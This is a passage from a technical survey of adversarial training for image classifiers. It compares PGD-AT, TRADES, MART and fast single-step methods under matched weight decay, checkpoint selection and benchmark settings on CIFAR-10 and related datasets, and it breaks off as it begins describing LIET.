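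### Combining the settings

Small gains from separate settings did not add up when the settings were combined. On WRN-34-10, Softplus alone raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.5 points and label smoothing of 0.2 alone raised it by 0.8, but together they raised it by only 0.7. Switching to eval mode lowered it by 0.3 points with the default settings and by 0.8 with Softplus and smoothing. With Softplus, eval mode and label smoothing of 0.1, the network scored 52.21%, compared with 52.19% for the default settings, and its clean accuracy was only 0.3 points higher.

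The differences were smaller still on WRN-34-20, where all the combinations at a weight decay of 5e-4 scored between 53.14% and 53.66%. The two lower values of weight decay scored more than 4 points lower. The higher value also helped when Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES and two faster training methods. They did not combine the lower values with smoothing or Softplus, so these runs do not test whether such additions help more when weight decay is badly chosen. That would matter for a new method that reduces overfitting, because its gain over an undertuned baseline might disappear at 5e-4.

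In the notes to their code, Pang and colleagues recommend this recipe for WRN-34-10:

- gradient descent with momentum, batch size 128 and weight decay 5e-4;
- 110 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 105;
- eval-mode batch normalisation when crafting the training perturbations.

This setting reached 87.38% clean accuracy and 51.93% under AutoAttack. The paper adds that smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2 and a smooth activation function may help, that warm-up is unnecessary, and that the architecture should have residual connections.

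The notes also call early stopping and weight decay "critical", and the measurements support this. They refer to the "insignificance" of batch size, which is fair only if the learning rate changes with it. They rate weaker training attacks as useful but warn that these may reduce worst-case robustness. Weaker attacks are harmful for anyone who ranks methods by AutoAttack accuracy.

### Limits of the evidence

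All of these experiments use CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for other datasets. Nearly all of the results come from single runs. The only exception is a retrained TRADES network, which they trained five times at each of two slightly different budgets, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.24 points under AutoAttack. Variation of this size cannot explain the effect of weight decay, but it makes the order of the smaller effects uncertain.

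Pang and colleagues probably chose checkpoints on the test images too. They do not state which data they used for the "best PGD-10 accuracy", although their conclusion advises tuning on validation sets. They built their code on *robust overfitting*, and their published training command does not turn validation on. This probably makes their scores a few tenths of a point too high, as in the check by Rice and colleagues. The bias is similar for every setting, so it hardly affects the comparison between weight decays.

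A more serious limitation is that the settings were not searched jointly. The results for batch size and activation functions suggest that the best weight decay depends on other choices. A full grid over three values of weight decay, four batch sizes, five levels of smoothing, two activation functions and two batch-normalisation modes would take 240 training runs for one method on one network. The default is therefore a good known setting for PGD-AT, but a better one may exist.

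### Searching over settings

Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* that no single choice of settings works everywhere, so even a thorough search on one dataset might not find settings that suit another. They varied the perturbation budget used in training and the share of each batch that consists of adversarial examples. They trained a small network called LeNet-5 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a 32-layer residual network on SVHN. On each dataset, they trained 50 combinations of the settings ten times each and averaged the results, so their measurements are much less noisy than those of Pang and colleagues.

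The most robust combinations were in different regions for MNIST and SVHN, and the SVHN results had several separate peaks. In a search over 50 combinations, the best training budget was about 1.6 times the test budget for both datasets, but the best share of adversarial examples was 86% for MNIST and 48% for SVHN. The most robust SVHN network had 40.0% robust accuracy under PGD and 70.9% clean accuracy. When Duesterwald and colleagues limited the loss of clean accuracy to 14 points, the search found a network with 38.3% robust accuracy and 85.6% clean accuracy. A search for robustness alone would have missed this gain of almost 15 points in clean accuracy for a loss of less than 2 in robust accuracy.

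This is good evidence that the two settings need tuning for each case, but weaker evidence about weight decay, which Duesterwald and colleagues did not vary. Part of the difference also comes from network size. They note that their SVHN network was too small to learn from strong attacks on every image, though other researchers had succeeded with a wider network. Standard PGD-AT still fixes both settings, training only on adversarial examples and usually with the same perturbation budget as in testing. If a new method adjusts either setting, a fair comparison should let the baseline adjust it too.

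The best settings can also depend on the attack. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) studied attackers who craft perturbations on a different network and transfer them, and attackers who repeatedly query the target network. Lower learning rates improved robustness to transferred attacks by up to 64%, while higher ones improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%. PGD is neither kind of attack, so these figures do not apply to PGD-AT, but they are a reason not to claim general robustness after tuning against one attack.

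Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, searched over training settings jointly, which Pang and colleagues did not do. They tested 19,208 configurations on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using about 50,000 GPU hours. Their networks could train on clean images first and on adversarial examples afterwards, and they mainly wanted to know whether the two phases need different learning rates, momentum and batch sizes. Allowing these settings to differ between phases raises the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560.

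Mendes and colleagues found that using separate settings for the two training phases reduced adversarial error by an average of 5% relative to sharing settings, when the best configuration of each kind was compared. A reduction of that size would lower an error of 50% to 47.5%. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 43%, but that figure comes from comparisons in which the first phase could have poor settings and the second phase either reused them or chose its own. Choosing better shared settings would have achieved most of that larger reduction. The configurations with the largest gains used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase.

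The search by Mendes and colleagues also suggests a way to tune with less compute. They trained the same configurations with attacks of different lengths and compared the errors. Errors with five or ten PGD steps correlated strongly with errors at twenty steps, with correlations above 0.8 and usually above 0.9. One-step attacks were less reliable, with correlations as low as 0.53 at larger budgets. Researchers can therefore use a shorter attack to discard poor settings and keep the full one for promising candidates. On SVHN, adding the number of attack steps to an existing search algorithm let it find an equally good configuration 2.1 times faster.

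The search was broad but coarse. Mendes and colleagues tried only two values each for the learning rate, momentum and batch size, and did not vary weight decay. They trained for at most 16 epochs, too few to show the late robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed.

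## TRADES, MART and PGD training under matched settings

Three papers compared TRADES with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 in 2019 and 2020, with conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues reported a lead of 9.6 points for TRADES. Rice and colleagues found that PGD-AT did as well or slightly better with early stopping. Later in 2020, Gowal and colleagues put TRADES ahead again by about 1 point and noted that this contradicted Rice and colleagues' finding. In their slides for the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations, Pang and colleagues compared the three results and concluded that nobody was wrong, because the papers had used different values of weight decay.

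| Study | TRADES weight decay | PGD-AT weight decay | More robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2e-4 | 2e-4 | TRADES |
| Rice and colleagues | 2e-4 | 5e-4 | PGD-AT, slightly |
| Gowal and colleagues | 5e-4 | 5e-4 | TRADES |

TRADES beat PGD-AT whenever both used the same weight decay, and fell behind when only PGD-AT used the better value. These results come from three studies that also differ in other ways, so they cannot prove that weight decay was the reason. Pang and colleagues' training runs are better evidence because they vary weight decay within one study.

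### Equal and unequal weight decay

The following results are for WRN-34-10 with a budget of 8/255 and batch normalisation in train mode while the attack crafts the training perturbations.

| Method and weight decay | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, 2e-4 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| PGD-AT, 5e-4 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| TRADES, 2e-4 | 84.50 | 54.60 | 50.94 |
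| TRADES, 5e-4 | 84.04 | 57.41 | 53.83 |

Under AutoAttack, TRADES leads by 2.22 points if both methods use 2e-4 and by 1.64 points if both use 5e-4. If only PGD-AT uses 5e-4, TRADES trails by 1.25 points:

$$\underbrace{50.94-52.19}_{-1.25} = \underbrace{(53.83-52.19)}_{1.64} - \underbrace{(53.83-50.94)}_{2.89}.$$

The first bracket is TRADES's lead at equal weight decay, and the second is the accuracy that TRADES loses by keeping 2e-4. The opposite mismatch, with 5e-4 for TRADES and 2e-4 for PGD-AT, would give TRADES a lead of 5.11 points. TRADES's lead over PGD-AT can therefore range from −1.25 to +5.11 points depending on weight decay, which is not part of either method.

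The PGD-10 column nearly reproduces the result of Rice and colleagues. They measured 56.8% for PGD-AT and 55.0% for TRADES, and the runs here with the same weight decays give 56.60% and 54.60%. Raising TRADES's weight decay to 5e-4 turns its deficit of 2.0 points into a lead of 0.8. This is good evidence for the explanation in the slides, since the comparison starts from almost the same scores and changes one setting.

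However, weight decay does not explain why TRADES's lead was so large in 2019. With weight decay set to 2e-4 for both methods, TRADES leads by 2.5 points under PGD-10, compared with 9.6 points in the original comparison. The PGD-AT score that Zhang and colleagues used, 47.04% under a twenty-step PGD attack, was for Mądry and colleagues' network, which had trained for 200 epochs without early stopping, against a seven-step attack instead of TRADES's ten-step one. Training to the end lowered the score of Rice and colleagues' PGD-AT network by 8.2 points, so the lack of early stopping probably accounts for most of the original lead.

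Pang and colleagues also trained both methods on two other networks. The next table gives TRADES's lead over PGD-AT under AutoAttack, in percentage points.

| Network | Both at 2e-4 | Both at 5e-4 | TRADES at 2e-4, PGD-AT at 5e-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | +0.45 | – |
| WRN-34-10 | +2.22 | +1.64 | −1.25 |
| WRN-34-20 | +2.15 | +0.96 | −2.08 |

The lead on ResNet-18 comes from comparing two single runs and is small enough to be noise. The ranking reverses in the same way on both Wide ResNets.

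The higher weight decay also seems to help PGD-AT more than TRADES. It adds 3.5 points to PGD-AT and 2.9 to TRADES on WRN-34-10, and 4.2 and 3.0 points on WRN-34-20. The difference between two such gains depends on four runs, so its standard deviation is about 0.5 points if each run varies as much as Gowal and colleagues' baseline, and the evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, TRADES's penalty on changed predictions may have some of the same effect as weight decay, and comparing TRADES with a poorly regularised baseline would exaggerate the penalty's benefit.

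### Other differences between the two recipes

The original recipes also differed in batch-normalisation mode. TRADES used eval mode, while PGD-AT used train mode. With a weight decay of 2e-4, switching from train to eval mode raises TRADES's AutoAttack accuracy from 50.94% to 51.54%. TRADES therefore trails PGD-AT by 0.65 points when each method keeps its original mode and weight decay, compared with 1.25 points when both use train mode. When both use eval mode and a weight decay of 5e-4, TRADES leads by 1.87 points. The mode changes the gap by about half a point but does not change which method leads.

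The attack starts from Gaussian noise in TRADES and uniform noise in PGD-AT, but this difference probably matters less. Pang and colleagues do not test it separately, but ten steps are enough to reach any part of the allowed range, so most of the effect should disappear by the last step.

It is unclear whether the two methods shared a training schedule. Pang and colleagues state that they train all their models for 110 epochs, but they also say that one retrained TRADES network differs from the original only in weight decay, and the original was trained for 76 epochs. The difference probably matters little, because both schedules end soon after the first drop in the learning rate.

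A larger uncertainty comes from the TRADES rerun. With the original weight decay, eval mode and budget of 0.031, it scored 51.85% under AutoAttack, while the network that Zhang and colleagues released scored 53.08%. This gap of 1.2 points is large compared with the variation between runs, even though the settings are nominally the same. The released network also beats PGD-AT with a weight decay of 5e-4, which scored 52.19%, and the slightly smaller budget explains only about 0.3 points of the released network's score. PGD-AT's lead under AutoAttack in the unequal comparison therefore depends on which TRADES network is used. TRADES's lead at equal weight decay is unaffected, because Pang and colleagues trained the networks in that comparison themselves.

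### TRADES as an undertuned baseline

Many papers after 2019 used TRADES as the main baseline, usually with its original weight decay. Pang and colleagues retrained it on WRN-34-10 with a weight decay of 5e-4 and eval mode, and obtained a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 53.94% over five random seeds. The best earlier entry on the AutoAttack leaderboard without extra data had reached 53.74% with a network twice as wide. On that wider architecture, WRN-34-20, the retrained TRADES reached 54.39%, so changing one setting returned a method from early 2019 to the top of the list in late 2020.

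This ranking is not a matched comparison either, because at least two of the four earlier entries that Pang and colleagues list beside their own used a weight decay of 2e-4 and might gain just as much from retraining. The result shows that the published scores did not establish an advance over TRADES, but not that the newer methods are worse.

Pang and colleagues say the new weight decay improved TRADES by about 4 points under AutoAttack and 1 point in clean accuracy. Those figures fit WRN-34-20 in eval mode, where the gains were 3.8 and 0.95 points. On WRN-34-10, the AutoAttack gain was between 2.0 and 2.9 points, depending on the perturbation budget and the mode.

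### A larger comparison with validation and repeated runs

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to measure the effects of the loss, the amount of data, the network size and several training settings. Most experiments changed one element of a PGD-AT baseline on WRN-28-10. The baseline used a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 5e-4, and it trained for 200 epochs, with the learning rate divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150.

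For every configuration, they followed the same steps:

1. Train two networks with the same settings.
2. During training, measure robust accuracy on the separate validation images with a forty-step PGD attack, and keep the best checkpoint of each network.
3. Choose the network with the higher validation score.
4. Test that network on all 10,000 test images with a stronger set of attacks.

The final test used the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, each with five restarts of 100 steps, and MultiTargeted, with ten restarts of 200 steps. MultiTargeted is a PGD attack that targets each wrong class in turn. For a network released by Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy was 53.38% under this test and 53.42% on the AutoAttack leaderboard, so results from the two tests are close enough to compare directly.

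Unlike Rice and colleagues in their main comparison, Gowal and colleagues did not use the test images to choose checkpoints. They also trained the baseline ten times, which shows how much the results vary between runs. They repeated the comparison with 500,000 extra images, taken from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images and labelled by an ordinary classifier.

| Method | Robust (%) | Robust, extra data (%) | Clean (%) | Clean, extra data (%) |
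|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 50.80 ± 0.23 | 58.41 ± 0.25 | 84.85 ± 1.20 | 90.93 ± 0.25 |
| TRADES | 51.91 | 59.45 | 82.74 | 88.36 |
| MART | 51.93 | 58.25 | 80.51 | 90.45 |

TRADES leads PGD-AT by 1.11 points without extra data and by 1.04 with it. Each lead is more than four times the baseline's standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if TRADES varies by a similar amount. The comparison slightly favours TRADES, because its score comes from the better of two runs, chosen on the validation images, while the baseline score is the mean of ten runs. But this selection adds only about 0.13 points on average, even if the validation scores rank the two runs perfectly.

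In a separate sweep over weight decay from zero to 5e-3, the chosen value of 5e-4 worked best for PGD-AT both with and without extra data. Without extra data, removing weight decay lowered its score by 5.06 points. Gowal and colleagues did not repeat the sweep for TRADES or MART, so the shared value may suit PGD-AT better than the other two.

### MART and weak attacks

MART, short for Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training, comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020). It treats an image differently depending on how well the network classifies the clean version. Write $x'$ for the perturbed image that PGD finds with the cross-entropy loss, and $p_k$ for the probability that the network gives to class $k$. The loss for one image is

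$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MART}} = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x),\,p(x')\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of PGD-AT. The second grows when the network gives a high probability to the most likely wrong class. The third is close to the penalty in TRADES, but it is weighted by $1-p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network gives the correct class on the clean image. This weight is 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and 0.8 when it is 0.2, so the penalty acts mainly on images that the network already misclassifies or classifies correctly with low confidence.

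In the comparison by Gowal and colleagues, MART is as robust as TRADES without extra data, but its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower than that of TRADES. With extra data, MART is no better than PGD-AT.

MART can look much more robust under a weak attack than under a strong one. A WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART and extra data had 71.08% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD but only 60.63% under their full set of attacks. Their best network of the same size, which used TRADES and several other improvements, scored 67.16% under forty-step PGD and 65.87% under the full set. A ranking by PGD accuracy would have put the MART network first by about 4 points, although it was about 5 points less robust under the full set.

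They attribute the drop to moderate gradient masking but do not identify the part of MART's loss that causes it. Another of their experiments suggests a possible cause. When they trained PGD-AT with an attack that maximises a margin loss (the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score), robust accuracy was 5.9 points lower under the full set of attacks than under forty-step PGD on the margin loss. The gap was 3.1 points for ordinary PGD-AT. MART's second term also involves the most likely wrong class, so it may have a similar effect. The analogy is loose because MART uses this term to update the weights, not to find perturbations.

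Masking could also have made the comparison unfair to MART. Gowal and colleagues chose checkpoints with a forty-step PGD attack, and if that attack overestimates the robustness of some MART checkpoints, the one they kept may not have been the most robust. They recommend using strong attacks on the validation images as well as in the final test. The shared training settings also came from PGD-AT, so the table does not give the best score MART could reach.

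### The source of TRADES's advantage

TRADES differs from PGD-AT in the loss that updates the weights and in the training attack, which in TRADES maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Gowal and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by combining each method's loss with three kinds of training attack. The table gives robust accuracy under their full set of evaluation attacks.

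| Loss that the training attack maximises | PGD-AT (%) | TRADES (%) | PGD-AT, extra data (%) | TRADES, extra data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 50.80 | 52.76 | 58.41 | 58.98 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 48.53 | 51.91 | 56.89 | 59.45 |
| Margin | 48.79 | 51.28 | 55.18 | 57.82 |

TRADES's loss gives robust accuracy 0.6 to 3.4 points higher for each of the three attacks, both with and without extra data. The choice of attack has a less consistent effect. Replacing TRADES's own attack with the cross-entropy attack raises its robust accuracy by 0.85 points without extra data but lowers it by 0.47 points with extra data. The advantage of TRADES therefore comes from the loss that updates the weights, and its own attack is not essential.

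### Clean accuracy and the choice of β

TRADES gives up some clean accuracy for its robustness. With a weight decay of 5e-4 and train mode, its clean accuracy is 2.3 points below that of PGD-AT on ResNet-18, 2.0 on WRN-34-10 and 1.1 on WRN-34-20. In the runs by Gowal and colleagues, it is 2.1 points lower without extra data and 2.6 with it. The 2.1-point difference is uncertain by itself because the baseline's clean accuracy varied by 1.2 points between runs, but TRADES is behind in all five comparisons.

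In TRADES, β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and a poor choice can hide any benefit of the method. With β = 1, Zhang and colleagues' network had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under their twenty-step attack. With β = 6, accuracy under the attack was 56.61%. Early-stopped PGD-AT reached 57.7% under the same attack in the experiments of Rice and colleagues, with 86.1% clean accuracy. Some of the gap between PGD-AT and TRADES with β = 1 comes from weight decay, but the ranking depends on β.

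Zhang and colleagues had tried ten values of β, from 0.1 to 5, on a ResNet-18. Robustness becomes more expensive as β rises:

| Change in β | Robust accuracy, twenty-step PGD | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | +3.5 points | −1.8 points |
| 2 to 3 | +1.5 points | −1.4 points |
| 3 to 4 | +0.6 points | −0.9 points |
| 4 to 5 | +0.4 points | −1.2 points |

Lowering β from 5 back to 3 would recover 2.1 points of clean accuracy and lose 1.0 point of robust accuracy. If the larger networks behave similarly, TRADES could match the clean accuracy of PGD-AT by giving up about 1 point of robust accuracy. Its lead in robust accuracy would then shrink from 1.6 to about 0.6 points in the WRN-34-10 runs of Pang and colleagues, and from 1.1 to about 0.1 points in the runs of Gowal and colleagues without extra data. This is a rough estimate, since the ResNet-18 experiments used a weaker attack and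 older settings. There is no direct measurement because neither later study reports results for different values of β.

PGD-AT has no β, but it can make a similar trade-off by training with a larger perturbation budget than the one used for testing. Gowal and colleagues tried training budgets 10% and 20% larger for both PGD-AT and TRADES, and always tested at 8/255.

| Training budget | PGD-AT (%) | TRADES (%) | PGD-AT, extra data (%) | TRADES, extra data (%) |
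|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.80 | 51.91 | 58.41 | 59.45 |
| 8.8/255 | 51.65 | 52.80 | 58.72 | 59.21 |
| 9.6/255 | 51.81 | 52.50 | 58.77 | 58.64 |

Without extra data, PGD-AT trained at 9.6/255 is only 0.1 points less robust than TRADES trained at 8/255, and its clean accuracy is 0.9 points higher. Gowal and colleagues conclude that a larger perturbation budget can close PGD-AT's gap to TRADES, and write that TRADES does not improve in the same way. Their appendix partly contradicts the second claim, because without extra data, training at 8.8/255 raises the robustness of TRADES by 0.9 points, almost as much as the best larger budget raises that of PGD-AT. The gap therefore closes only if the budget is tuned for PGD-AT but not for TRADES.

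With the best of the three budgets for each method, TRADES leads in robust accuracy by 1.0 point without extra data and by 0.7 points with it. Its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower without extra data and 1.0 point lower with it. These leads are less certain than the comparison at 8/255 because each method's budget was selected by test score. TRADES also still has one advantage, because β had already been tuned on CIFAR-10 before either study began, while PGD-AT was tuned only over these three budgets.

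## Fast adversarial training and the choice of PGD baseline

PGD-AT with a ten-step attack needs eleven forward and backward passes through the network for each update, while fast adversarial training methods usually need only two or three. Papers on these methods often claim that they match PGD-AT in much less time, and such a claim depends on how robust the PGD-AT baseline is and how long it took to train.

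### Single-step training

The simplest fast method replaces PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step from the clean image that moves every pixel value by the whole budget:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training on such examples in 2014, but researchers gave up on the idea after multi-step attacks broke the resulting networks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, revived it by starting from a random point in the allowed range:

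$$\delta^{(0)} \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \operatorname{proj}_\Delta\Big(\delta^{(0)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(0)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at a budget of 8/255, with three random seeds per setting. The cyclic learning rate rose linearly from zero to a maximum, then fell back to zero. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

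| Starting point | Step size | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

The two zeros come from what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs, robust accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, although the network still resists FGSM. Robust overfitting is gradual and lowers robust accuracy only on the test images.

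Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. From a clean image, FGSM changes each pixel value by $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $\varepsilon$. A step of 16/255 from a random start always ends at the edge of the allowed range too. The network learns to resist changes of these sizes but stays vulnerable to the ones in between. A five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch is enough to detect the collapse. Stopping training at that point gave 38.86% robust accuracy for the clean start and 40.38% for the large step. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the problem as common.

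### PGD-AT with the same speed-ups

Wong and colleagues took the cyclic learning rate from DAWNBench, a competition in training networks quickly. They also used mixed-precision arithmetic, which does much of the calculation with numbers stored in fewer bits. Neither technique is specific to FGSM, so they also applied them to seven-step PGD-AT and to "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method by Shafahi and colleagues. Free training uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, and repeats every batch several times.

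This comparison was fairer than most because Wong and colleagues chose the maximum learning rate separately for each method. They used the largest value that did not make the training loss diverge, which was 0.2 for FGSM and PGD-AT and 0.04 for free training.

| Method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| Free training, published result | 85.96 | 46.33 | 785 |
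| Free training with speed-ups | 78.38 | 46.18 | 21 |
| PGD-AT, published result | 87.30 | 45.80 | 4,966 |
| PGD-AT with speed-ups | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |

According to the abstract, FGSM with a random start is "as effective as PGD-based training". That is true of the published PGD-AT score but not of the retrained one:

$$\underbrace{46.06-45.80}_{0.26} = \underbrace{(46.06-50.69)}_{-4.63} + \underbrace{(50.69-45.80)}_{4.89}.$$

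The gap in the last bracket reflects more than tuning, because the published score came from a different network and a weaker attack. The stronger attack would have lowered the published score and widened the gap.

The speed-ups cut PGD-AT's training time from 83 hours to 69 minutes. Wong and colleagues also looked for the fewest epochs each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy. FGSM needed 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, PGD-AT needed 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes, and free training needed 80 epochs and 17.4 minutes. FGSM was therefore about 780 times faster than the original PGD-AT code on the same hardware. But the shorter schedule, mixed precision and the change of network made PGD-AT itself about 280 times faster, so the single-step attack contributed only the remaining factor of 2.8.

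The 45% target also favours FGSM, whose best score was 46.06%. FGSM was the best of the three methods with ten minutes of training time, but PGD-AT was clearly better with an hour or more.

Free training fared worse on ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, its original recipe reached 31.1% robust accuracy in 52 hours, while FGSM training reached 30.2% in 12 hours. When Wong and colleagues put free training on the FGSM schedule, it reached at most 22.3% in 15 epochs and 27.8% in 30 epochs, and the 30-epoch run took as much compute as the FGSM run. They warned that they had not tuned this schedule for free training, so the low scores do not show that the method is incompatible with the speed-ups.

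### Weight decay in fast training

Pang and colleagues ran both fast methods on WRN-34-10 to see whether their findings about weight decay carried over. They used FGSM training with a random start for 15 epochs, and free training for 24 epochs with four repeats of each batch. The table also includes their PGD-AT results on the same network.

| Method | AutoAttack, 2e-4 (%) | AutoAttack, 5e-4 (%) | Gain |
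|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 42.99 | 44.06 | +1.07 |
| Free training | 44.24 | 45.66 | +1.42 |
| PGD-AT | 48.72 | 52.19 | +3.47 |

The higher weight decay helps all three methods, but PGD-AT gains two to three times as much as the fast methods. The fast methods' short schedules are a likely reason. The learning rate averaged 0.1 over the 15 epochs of FGSM training, whereas PGD-AT spent 100 epochs at 0.1 before its first drop. Weight decay shrinks the weights at each update in proportion to the learning rate, so its total effect was roughly seven times as large in the PGD-AT runs. A shorter run also leaves less time for the overfitting that weight decay counteracts.

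PGD-AT leads FGSM by 5.7 points when both use 2e-4 and by 8.1 points when both use 5e-4. Using the poorer value, 2e-4, for both therefore makes FGSM look closer to PGD-AT than it is. Label smoothing of 0.1 had smaller effects, adding 0.4 points to FGSM and 0.3 to free training. All of these figures come from single runs.

### Two PGD-AT baselines in one benchmark

Dozens of fast methods have appeared since 2020, many with their own schedules and additions. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented about twenty of them in one codebase and trained them with the same settings. It used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a pre-activation ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Training lasted 100 epochs with a batch size of 128, weight decay of 5e-4 and a cyclic learning rate. Pan and Yao held out 1,000 training images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet),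 kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on those images, and averaged the results over three seeds.

The benchmark contains two versions of PGD-AT, one plain and one with weight averaging, where the evaluated model uses a running average of the weights. The table compares both versions with five fast methods under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Time on CIFAR-10 (s) |
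|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, plain | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| PGD-AT, weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 7,027 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 2,937 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 | 2,647 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 26.20 ± 0.26 | 18.74 ± 0.11 | 1,824 |
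| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 1,902 |

FGSM-RS is the random-start method of Wong and colleagues, and FGSM-RS-CS is the same method with an added technique for smoother convergence. FGSM-PGI starts each perturbation from gradients of earlier iterations.

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can "match or surpass" PGD-AT with much less computation. This is true of most fast methods when the baseline is plain PGD-AT, which has a lower AutoAttack accuracy than 15 of 19 methods on CIFAR-10, 13 of 19 on CIFAR-100 and 11 of 18 on Tiny-ImageNet. No fast method beats PGD-AT with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Only LIET does on Tiny-ImageNet, and its lead of 0.11 points is within the variation between seeds.

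Weight averaging adds about 1% to PGD-AT's training time on CIFAR-10, so compute is no reason to prefer the plain baseline. Pan and Yao use the weight-averaged version when they discuss individual results, and they accurately call the best single-step methods "highly competitive" with it. But their abstract and conclusion mention only "PGD-AT", and a reader who looks up that name in the results will find the weaker baseline.

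Here too, the ranking depends on the attack. Six fast methods beat PGD-AT with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10, with LIET ahead by 1.6 points, but none of them beats it under AutoAttack.

The claim about training time is much better supported than the claim about robustness. LIET trains 2.5 to 3 times faster than PGD-AT with weight averaging on the three datasets, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only half a point lower. FGSM-RS-CS takes about a quarter of PGD-AT's time on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy is 1.9 points lower.

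### The settings of the plain baseline

Pan and Yao state that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing of 0.4 to every method, but that would make their two versions of PGD-AT identical. The plain version must have been trained without weight averaging, and they do not say whether it also differed in other ways. Each run loads a configuration file for its method as well as the shared one, so a method's settings could differ from the shared settings.

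Earlier results suggest that the lack of weight averaging is not the whole explanation. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced LIET, tested both versions of PGD-AT with nearly the same setup. The next table compares results from three studies that trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD-AT.

| Study | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
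|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting* | 82.32 | 53.76 | 48.68 |
| Pan and Yao | 85.35 | 48.35 | 44.33 |

The first two studies agree closely, but the benchmark's plain baseline is about 4 points less robust than theirs and has 3 points more clean accuracy. Robust overfitting produces this pattern. In Rice and colleagues' training log, a similar network ended at 83.3% clean accuracy and 48.1% under PGD-10. The benchmark's plain PGD-AT score therefore most likely comes from a late checkpoint, despite the stated rule for choosing one. A lack of label smoothing would explain much less of the gap, since Pang and colleagues found that smoothing of 0.4 added only 0.3 points under AutoAttack on ResNet-18.

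CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern, with 21.44% under AutoAttack in the benchmark and 25.48% in the earlier paper. Tiny-ImageNet does not, since the benchmark's score is higher there, at 17.04% against 16.00%. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the earlier figure varied by a full point between seeds.

With weight averaging, PGD-AT scored 50.26%, 26.84% and 19.62% in the earlier paper, within 0.25 points of its benchmark score on every dataset. This makes it the more reliable baseline as well as the stronger one. The benchmark's 6.2-point gap on CIFAR-10 between PGD-AT with and without weight averaging overstates the benefit of averaging, which was 1.6 points in the earlier paper.

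### How LIET compares with PGD-AT

LIET stands for Label Information Elimination Training. Its authors argue that single-step perturbations carry information about the label, which the network can learn to read instead of learning to resist the attack. Each update goes through these steps:

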